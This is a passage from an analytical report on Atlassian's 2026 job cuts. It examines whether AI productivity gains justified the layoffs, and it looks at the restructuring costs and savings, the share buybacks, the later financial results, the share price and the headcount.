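Measurements of output show smaller gains. In a study that Atlassian ran with DX, the company it bought in 2025, professional engineering teams increased their use of AI by 65% but delivered software at most 15% faster, and often only about 10% faster. DX reported similar gains in completed pull requests, of about 10% to 15% at most organisations, with a median nearer 8%. These studies covered a range of organisations, so Atlassian's own gain may have been different.

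If the cut reduced research and development from about 8,040 people to 7,140, each remaining employee would have to produce almost 13% more on average to keep total output the same. That is within DX's range of 10% to 15%, but well above its median. On these rough figures, AI could have made up for much of the lost labour, but it would have left little or no spare capacity to work on Atlassian's long list of unbuilt features.

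The gains are modest partly because developers spend little of their time coding. Atlassian research put the share at 16%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026). If AI cut that time to zero and nothing else changed, developers could produce about 19% more. Larger gains would require using AI in planning, testing and review as well.

Atlassian found a gain of the same size among its customers. In a sample of 3,400 code repositories, teams that had adopted Rovo Dev completed 19% more pull requests a month than teams that had not. The company matched the two groups on earlier activity, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams that choose a new tool may also be more ambitious or better managed. More pull requests also do not necessarily mean more useful software, since a developer can split one change into three.

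Some reports from inside Atlassian describe much larger effects. A team of five used AI agents to build an application for planning employees' pay. One of its engineers estimated that each member produced about five times as much as engineers who built a comparable product the traditional way, judging by lines of code, complexity, database size and connections to other systems. This is a single case, assessed by a member of the team, and such measures can overstate output because AI sometimes writes longer or more complicated code than necessary. But even if the true figure were half as large, a small team starting a new product could achieve far larger gains than the average DX found.

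*Leading with Context* reports that Atlassian's heaviest AI users, the top 10% in each function, completed 19.5 times as many pull requests and 4.4 times as many Jira tasks as their colleagues, after Atlassian adjusted for experience and past performance. An engineer who gives agents dozens of small coding jobs will have both high AI use and a lot of pull requests, so AI use and pull requests partly measure the same activity. The smaller difference in Jira tasks is probably closer to the difference in useful work, though tasks vary in size.

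Atlassian also interviewed 15 of its most productive engineers, all of whom worked on older, complicated software. Nearly all said they could manage only two to four demanding tasks at once, however many agents were available. Several linked working on too many tasks at once to anxiety and near-burnout. As agents wrote more code, human review became the new bottleneck. Dismissing experienced engineers could make the delay worse, because they are often the best reviewers.

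### How well the measures match the cuts

The clearest evidence that AI was doing employees' work comes from support, but support lost relatively few jobs in March. Research and development lost the most, and the evidence there consists of reported time savings, moderate average gains and exceptional results from some teams.

Atlassian has also published results for other departments, but the savings are small compared with 1,600 jobs. Software that groups related IT alerts saved 839 hours in one month. Atlassian equates this to eight full-time engineers, though at 40 hours a week it is closer to five. The company expects a finance and legal system that processes invoices and contracts to free 19,000 hours a year once it is fully in use, or about 11 jobs at 1,800 hours each. In its first month, an AI agent that prepares sales staff for calls more than doubled the share of calls that led to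 a further step or a sale, which is a reason to keep salespeople.

These examples may be only some of what AI does at Atlassian. The company says its use of AI grew 176-fold from June 2025, to more than 5.3 million actions a week. But an action can be as small as one chat message or one edit, so the total does not show how much labour AI replaced. The number of agents does not show this either. More than 15,000 were active in a single month, slightly more than the 14,500 employees Atlassian reported, but this does not mean that agents were doing half the work.

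Much of the growth also came late, with the sharpest increases following product launches in February and April 2026. The average user of AI at the company went from 69 actions a week in October 2025 to 429 in May 2026. Managers had little experience of AI use on this scale when they were choosing which jobs to cut. They may have cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do later. That would fit Cannon-Brookes's statement that AI changed the number of roles needed, which could be true even if AI was not yet doing all that work.

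### What outside observers thought

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued that AI allows software companies to work with fewer resources. The DX results give this some support, since a company whose engineers produce 10% more can deliver the same software with about 9% fewer of them. But a growing company could use the same gain to build more, so Luria's argument better explains how Atlassian could manage with fewer engineers than why it chose to cut them.

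The consultant Adam Barty called the layoffs a defensive move. They could reassure investors about profit and free up money for competing AI products even if the remaining staff were no more productive. The timing fits this view well, since the layoffs followed a collapse in the share price rather than a published breakthrough in Atlassian's use of AI.

An employee blamed overhiring instead. The workforce grew quickly, by up to 15% in the year to June 2025, but Business Chief reported that revenue grew faster, by 20%. Overhiring could still be the cause if Atlassian already had too many people in 2024, or if the extra staff were concentrated in a few teams. The reported pause in hiring engineers in early 2026 suggests that managers thought they had enough, though a company short of money would also have paused hiring.

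### The charge of AI washing

AI washing means crediting AI for job cuts made for other reasons. It appeals to executives because they can say that AI has made the company more efficient, which suggests it is ahead of its competitors, instead of admitting that they hired too many people. A company that sells AI products can also use the layoffs to advertise them.

Business Chief quoted Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as saying at a conference in India in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", as well as some real replacement of workers by AI. He said he did not know the exact percentage, so these remarks do not support a claim that he put AI's share of job losses at under 1%.

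The best-known count of layoffs linked to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It found that US employers cited AI for more than 54,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5%. The count relies on the reasons employers give, so it is too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and too low if they don't mention work that AI has taken over.

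Layoffs like Atlassian's are hard to classify. All 1,600 job cuts could be counted as connected with AI, because some of the savings were meant for AI, but the company's announcement gave no figure for jobs whose work AI had taken over.

A better test would compare teams inside the company. Suppose two support teams handled similar questions, but one began using AI six months earlier. If that team could lose more staff than the other without longer waits or more repeat complaints, AI was probably doing some of its work. For engineers, Atlassian could check whether the teams that gained most from AI also lost the most jobs, and whether they still delivered as much software. Atlassian has much of the data for this in Jira, but it has not published the job cuts by team.

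The charge of AI washing is only partly fair in Atlassian's case. Cannon-Brookes openly named profit as an aim, and he did not say that AI had taken over a tenth of the company's work. His remark about the number of roles is easier to criticise, because he gave no examples. The figures published since come closest to backing it up for support roles, but relatively few of the jobs cut were in support.

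### Planning for people and AI together

Atlassian has since begun to treat AI as part of its workforce planning. In July it described a new post, director of capacity planning for people and AI. Planners traditionally estimate how many people a department needs, but the new director is meant to estimate how much work a department has and what mix of employees and AI agents should do it.

A plan like this may or may not reduce the number of jobs. One of Atlassian's goals for the year to June 2027 is to free 30% of recruiters' capacity, which in a team of ten would equal the working time of three people. The company could then employ three fewer recruiters, fill more vacancies with the same ten, or give them longer to assess each candidate. Atlassian said it expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but that those jobs would need very different skills.

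In its new post, four months after the layoffs, Atlassian still described planning AI capacity alongside headcount as something human resources departments needed to learn. That makes it seem unlikely that the company chose the 1,600 jobs using a detailed model of what AI could do, though it may have made simpler estimates before March.

Some teams are already organised differently. A group of engineers who build AI tools for other departments has three levels of staff, compared with five in a similar engineering organisation. Atlassian also combined the group's product manager and engineer roles into one job. This is an example of the "role blending" Cannon-Brookes later predicted, though the company did not link it to the March cut.

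Avani Prabhakar, the people and AI chief, described the division of work in more detail in the interview Dina published in October. She said every team has an "AI working agreement" on where its members may and may not use AI. Recruiters, for example, learn which decisions they make and which the AI makes. Product researchers may not put company information into an AI tool. So AI makes some decisions at Atlassian, but Prabhakar did not say which recruitment decisions it makes or how many people used to make them.

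Prabhakar gives 56% as a super user's effect on teammates' use of AI, but the July report gives the same figure as a rise in the team's performance. If Prabhakar's description is correct, the figure does not measure output.

Atlassian limits the cost of AI by giving each employee an "AI wallet", a monthly allowance that depends on their role. Anyone who needs more must get approval and explain which piece of work it will improve. Prabhakar warned against rewarding employees for using more tokens, because that would give them a reason to waste tokens.

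## What the cut cost, what it saved and what followed

The March cut cost Atlassian $224 million, which the company estimated it would recover in savings in about six months. It planned to put only part of the savings into AI and sales. In the same quarter, it spent more than four times the cost of the cut buying back its own shares. Its profits and share price later rose sharply, mainly because revenue was much higher than the company had forecast.

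### The charge

When it announced the cut, Atlassian forecast a restructuring charge of $225 million to $236 million. The charge for January to March was $223.8 million, just below that range, according to results Atlassian (2026) published on 30 April. The forecast was easy to make accurately because the company had already set the severance formula and fewer than three weeks of the quarter remained.

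| Part of the charge | $ million | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|
| Severance and other termination benefits | 170 | 94 paid by the end of March, 76 due from April to June |
| Offices given up | 54 | Little immediate effect, because rent continues under existing leases |
| **Total** | **224** | |

The office figure is what remains after subtracting severance, and the annual accounts support it. Atlassian wrote down leases and office fittings by $80.3 million in FY26. About $26.4 million of that came from the July to September 2025 restructuring, which leaves $53.9 million for March.

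Atlassian wrote down its rights to use leased offices, which fell from $169 million in June 2025 to $120 million in March 2026. The write-down did not end the leases, and the rent Atlassian owed on them stayed at about $250 million. The company will save cash on the empty space only if it finds a subtenant, negotiates an early exit or lets the lease run out.

The charge reduced Atlassian's taxes by only about $0.7 million, so shareholders bore nearly all of it. Without the charge, Atlassian would have made an operating profit of $167.5 million for the quarter instead of a loss of $56.3 million.

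### How much the cut saved

In the April shareholder letter, James Chuong estimated that lower staff and office costs would add about 7 percentage points to Atlassian's GAAP operating margin from April to June and about 5 points to its non-GAAP margin. Atlassian expected revenue of $1,653 million to $1,661 million for those three months. The table applies Chuong's estimates to the midpoint of that range, $1,657 million.

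| Saving | GAAP | Non-GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 7% | 5% |
| Per quarter | $116 million | $83 million |
| Per year | $464 million | $331 million |
| Per year for each of the 1,600 jobs | $290,000 | $207,000 |

These are estimates. Chuong gave rounded percentages, so a GAAP saving described as 7 points could be from about $108 million to $124 million a quarter. Atlassian does not appear to have published the actual saving.

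The GAAP saving is larger because it includes stock pay, which accounts for about $33 million of the difference each quarter. Total stock pay fell by more than that, from $452.6 million in the October–December quarter to $394.5 million in the April–June quarter. Other factors must also have reduced it, such as employees resigning and forfeiting shares, or the slower hiring before the cut.

Saving $116 million a quarter, Atlassian would recover the whole charge in a little under six months. The non-GAAP saving of $83 million a quarter would cover the $170 million in severance in just over six months. The second calculation is closer to the effect on cash because it leaves out stock pay and the office write-down. If the full savings began in April, they had covered the cost of the cut by about the end of September 2026.

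Neither calculation includes the value of the work Atlassian lost. If a dismissed team would have finished a product that earned $20 million a year, the company also loses that amount, but it won't appear in any restructuring charge.

The savings per job are also higher than the average pay of the people who left, because they include office costs and what the company spent on payroll taxes, health insurance, equipment and software for each employee. The offices probably make only a small difference. If the $54 million written off related to leases with five years left, the saving would be about $11 million a year, or $7,000 per job. With two years left, it would be $27 million a year, or $17,000 per job. Part of that saving exists only in the accounts, because Atlassian still owes the rent.

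### Whether the savings paid for AI

Cannon-Brookes said the cut would help Atlassian "self-fund" more investment in AI and enterprise sales. Seven weeks later, Chuong wrote that the company would reinvest "a portion" of the savings in FY27. He did not say how large a portion, or how the company would divide it between AI and sales.

Atlassian reports its spending by function, with no separate line for AI, but the breakdown still gives some clues. The table compares the last full quarter before the cut with the first one after it. Neither quarter includes a restructuring charge.

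| $ million | October to December 2025 | April to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 826 | 760 | -66 |
| *of which stock pay* | 325 | 282 | -43 |
| Marketing and sales | 376 | 389 | +13 |

Sales spending rose despite the job losses, as the company had said it would. From April to June it was 24% higher than a year earlier, while research and development spending rose only 8% and revenue rose 28%. In the *TEAM Q4 2026 Shareholder Letter*, Cannon-Brookes reported record numbers of contracts worth more than $1 million, $3 million and $5 million a year. That is encouraging for the enterprise strategy, but such contracts often take many months to negotiate, so salespeople probably began work on many of them before March.

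Research and development costs are harder to interpret. Excluding stock pay, they fell by only about $23 million a quarter. If research and development accounted for 62% of the non-GAAP savings, the same as its share of the severance, its costs should have fallen by about $51 million. Other costs within it seem to have risen by nearly $30 million. Computing power for AI could explain the increase, but so could pay rises, new hires or a full quarter of DX's costs.

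In FY27, more AI spending should show up in the cost of revenue, which includes running Rovo for customers. In August, Atlassian forecast revenue growth of 13% and a GAAP gross margin of 84.5%, which together imply a cost of revenue of about $1,150 million. That is roughly $200 million, or 22%, more than the $944 million in FY26 before restructuring charges. Chuong said in April that the gross margin was under pressure from customers moving to the cloud, which Atlassian has to host, and from customers using Rovo more. Only the second is AI spending, and he did not give separate figures for the two.

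Atlassian's forecast for operating profit also suggests that it did not expect to keep the savings as profit. It predicted a GAAP operating margin of 4.5% for FY27, compared with 4.4% in FY26 if restructuring charges are excluded. But FY26 included only about one quarter of savings. Three more quarters at $116 million each would add almost 5 points, lifting the margin to about 9% if nothing else changed.

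Reinvestment and the decline of Data Center both help explain the lower forecast. Atlassian expected Data Center revenue to fall by 17%, or about $311 million. Much of that revenue is licence income that costs little to produce, so the decline could offset most of the extra savings even before the company spent more on AI. Chuong also tends to forecast cautiously, as later results showed.

### The $1 billion spent on shares

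From January to March, Atlassian bought back 11.8 million shares for $1.0 billion. That was more than two years of the GAAP savings from the job cuts, or three years of the non-GAAP savings. It spent another $359 million on buybacks from April to June, which brought the total for FY26 to $1.8 billion, up from $779 million the year before. The FY26 total exceeded the year's free cash flow of $1.3 billion.

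In a buyback, a company buys shares from investors and usually cancels them. Each remaining share then represents a larger part of the business. If a company earns $100 a year and has 100 shares, it earns $1 per share. If it buys back and cancels four, it earns about $1.04 per share, although it is no more profitable and has less cash.

A company that pays its staff in shares also uses buybacks to stop the total number of shares from growing. If it gives employees four new shares and buys four back, existing investors keep the same stake, but the stock pay has cost the company cash. Atlassian recorded $1.6 billion of stock pay in FY26, close to what it spent on buybacks, so much of the free cash flow that investors might treat as left over for them went on offsetting employees' shares.

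The low share price made it cheaper for Atlassian to offset the shares it gave employees. It bought back shares at an average of about $85 from January to March, while the shares it still owed employees had an average value of $177.56 when granted. A dollar of buybacks therefore removed about twice as many shares as a dollar of recorded stock pay added. Between the April–June quarter of 2025 and the same quarter a year later, the average number of shares outstanding fell from 262.9 million to 252.8 million, so the buybacks removed more shares than employees received.

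Atlassian told shareholders in April that the buybacks would reduce its diluted share count, which includes some shares promised to staff, by about 2.5% over the year. A company that believes its shares are undervalued can also benefit its remaining investors by buying at that price. Cannon-Brookes appeared to believe this of Atlassian's shares, as he announced on 6 August that he planned to buy up to $250 million of them with his own money. He would do so under a trading plan arranged in advance, which helps executives show that they did not trade on inside information.

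Atlassian's share purchase has worked out well so far. The shares it bought for $1.0 billion would have cost $1.8 billion at the early November price of about $154. This outcome was uncertain in March, when many investors feared the price would keep falling.

The buyback makes it hard to argue that Atlassian lacked the cash for AI. It could have spent the $1.0 billion on AI instead, or on keeping the 1,600 employees for about another two years. Either choice would have lowered its reported profits, because wages, computing power and sales commissions count as operating expenses and buybacks do not. A company trying to show an operating profit can therefore spend $1 billion on its own shares without hurting its margin, but the same amount spent on AI would have been many times Atlassian's operating profit for FY26.

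"Self-fund" makes more sense as a statement about profit than about cash. Atlassian wanted to spend more on AI and sales without raising its total costs as a share of revenue, and cutting jobs made that possible.

Interest income fell to $9.2 million in April to June 2026, from $30.4 million a year earlier. The buybacks contributed to that fall and so lowered net profit.

### Results since the cut

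Atlassian reported three sets of quarterly results between the announcement and early November 2026. For comparison, the first column shows the last quarter before the cut.

| Measure | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ million | 1,586 | 1,787 | 1,766 | 1,772 |
| Revenue growth from a year earlier | 23% | 32% | 28% | 24% |
| Cloud revenue growth | 26% | 29% | 31% | 31% |
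| Non-GAAP operating margin | 27% | 34% | 36% | 32% |
| Net profit or loss, $ million | -43 | -98 | +139 | about +90 |

The 32% growth in January to March overstates how fast demand was rising. Data Center revenue rose 44% to $561 million, partly because Atlassian plans to retire the product and now has to recognise more of each contract's value at the start. For example, if a customer pays $120,000 for a year from 1 March and half the price counts as a licence, Atlassian records $60,000 immediately and spreads the rest over 12 months, for a total of $65,000 by the end of March. If the licence share rises to 80%, it records $98,000 by the same date, leaving less revenue for later quarters.

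Price increases and customers buying early also raised revenue growth. If Data Center revenue had grown by 20%, as it did in the previous quarter, total revenue would have grown by about 25% instead of 32%. The 29% growth in Cloud revenue is a better guide to the underlying business.

In the next quarter, Atlassian made the profit that Cannon-Brookes had wanted. Its operating profit from April to June was $211 million, a GAAP margin of 12%, compared with its forecast of 4.5%. Most of the difference came from revenue, which was about $109 million above the midpoint of the forecast. Cloud and Data Center each contributed almost half of that extra revenue, and other products contributed a small amount. Costs were about $27 million lower than the forecast implied.

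That forecast already included the job cuts, which added 7 percentage points to the margin. Without them, Atlassian would have forecast a loss, with a margin of about -2.5%. But with the revenue it actually received, it would have made an operating profit of about $95 million for the quarter even without the cuts. The $116 million they saved more than doubled that profit.

This does not show that the layoffs were unnecessary. In March, management did not know that revenue would be so strong, and it wanted lasting profits. One quarter with a lot of Data Center licence revenue is poor evidence that profits will last. For the whole of FY26, Atlassian made a GAAP operating profit of $10 million, after $279.5 million of restructuring charges from the March cut and the earlier one in 2025. A tax charge of about $76 million then left it with a net loss.

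Atlassian made a net profit again from July to September. It earned $0.35 a share, which works out at roughly $90 million, and its non-GAAP operating margin was 32%, above the 28.5% it had forecast. A year earlier it made a net loss of $51.9 million, according to Capital Brief's *Atlassian trims Q1 loss as revenue jumps 21%*.

*Atlassian Says Cloud Growth Is About to Slow More Than Expected* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the company then raised its FY27 revenue growth forecast from 13% to about 13.75%. It also raised its non-GAAP margin forecast from 25% to about 25.5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026). With margins of 32% in the first quarter and 26% in the second, the full-year forecast implies an average of only about 22% for the second half. The new margin forecasts therefore suggest that profitability would fall, although the article takes them as a sign that it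 was expanding. Either Atlassian planned to increase its spending considerably, which would fit its promise to reinvest, or its forecast was cautious again.

These results come too early to show whether the layoffs damaged Atlassian's products. Customers in 2026 were mostly paying for software built before March. If the company is now building less or fixing faults more slowly, customers may take a year or more to react.

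### The share price

Atlassian's shares did not recover straight away, slipping from about $73 on the evening of 12 March to $69.71 by 28 April, according to Stock Analysis' *Atlassian Corporation (TEAM)*. Google Finance listed a low of $56.01 for the year to early August but did not give the date of that low.

| Results published | Price before | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | $69.71 two days earlier | Up 13.6% |
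| 6 August | $110.17 | Up 33% to $146.21 after hours |
| 5 November | $183.29 | Down 16% to $154.00 after hours |

The April figure comes from Barchart, which also reported that revenue beat analysts' estimates by 5.4%. Including that jump, the shares rose by more than half between 28 April and the August results, so investors had become more optimistic before Atlassian reported its first profit since the cut.

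Reports differ slightly on the August starting price. Ehsan gives $106.90, which is below the lowest price Google Finance shows for that day and may be from a different time. Both sources put the shares well above $100, and SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026) confirms the size of the jump. In that headline, SiliconANGLE attributes the jump to cloud growth rather than lower costs.

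By 29 October the shares had reached $204.10. They were already falling before the November results, and stock markets dropped steeply on the day the results came out, with the S&P 500 index of large American companies losing 4.8%. FinancialContent's *Atlassian’s (NASDAQ:TEAM) Q3 CY2026* (2026) put Atlassian's additional after-hours fall at 17.6%, a little more than Ehsan's figure.

Investors sold because of the growth forecast. Atlassian expected cloud revenue to grow by about 27% in the next quarter, down from 31%. It expected annual recurring revenue from subscriptions to be growing by about 18.5% at the end of FY27, compared with 22.5% in September. Mizuho analyst Gregg Moskowitz said the slowdown in cloud growth was larger than the company had implied three months earlier.

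Chuong replied that he was being prudent about the economy, that the purchase of DX would soon stop adding to year-on-year growth, and that some contracts had shifted revenue from cloud to Data Center. Ehsan accepted this and called the slowdown mostly mechanical. Atlassian's record gives that view some support, since it had forecast 28.5% cloud growth for July to September and achieved 31%.

InTickers' *Atlassian Corporation (TEAM) Stock Analysis*, dated Sunday 8 November, lists the share price as $153.68, presumably the previous Friday's close. That was more than double the price on the day after the layoffs, but about 5% below the price at the end of 2025.

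The job cuts probably helped the recovery by making the profit forecasts more believable, but they can't explain much of its timing. The shares were lower seven weeks after the announcement than on the day after it, and the two largest reactions to results followed changes in expected cloud growth. In both February and November, investors seemed to care more about whether customers would keep buying Atlassian's software than about how many people it employed.

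### Headcount and hiring since March

In October 2026, Morningstar's *Atlassian Corp* profile listed 13,301 employees. It gave no date for the figure, but company profiles usually use the headcount from the latest annual report, so this is probably the total for 30 June 2026. The earlier figures below come from Stock Analysis.

| 30 June | Employees | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,433 | +31% |
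| 2022 | 8,813 | +37% |
| 2023 | 10,726 | +22% |
| 2024 | 12,157 | +13% |
| 2025 | 13,813 | +14% |
| 2026 (probable date) | 13,301 | -4% |

If the date is right, Atlassian had 1,325 fewer employees than in December, a fall of 9%. Cutting 1,600 jobs from the December total of 14,626 would leave 13,026, which is 275 fewer than Morningstar lists. The difference could be due to hiring before or after the cut, or to employees in countries with longer consultation periods who had not yet left.

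The number also makes it unlikely that Atlassian had 16,000 employees in March, the total that a cut of exactly 10% would imply. With that many, it would have had to lose another 1,100 people by the summer.

There is no sign that Atlassian quickly replaced most of the people it dismissed. Net hiring of 275 would equal about a sixth of the jobs cut, and the company has not said which teams any new employees joined. Higher sales spending and lower research and development spending suggest that it prioritized sales, but a department's spending can rise without more staff.

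Atlassian did hire a chief product officer for enterprise and emerging products, Ken Exner, who joined on 4 August. He came from Elastic, a search software company where he managed three businesses, and had earlier worked at Amazon Web Services. He is responsible for Atlassian's product collections for service desks, strategy, product management and software development, as well as security and compliance for large organisations. His role fits the shift towards enterprise customers that the layoffs were partly meant to fund.

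Reports in November 2026 that Atlassian was cutting 10% of its staff probably repeat the March announcement. The percentage is the same, and 24/7 Wall St.'s account of the 5 November results mentions no new layoffs or restructuring charge. A second cut of that size would probably cost enough to require Atlassian to notify the US securities regulator within four business days of committing to it, as it did in March.
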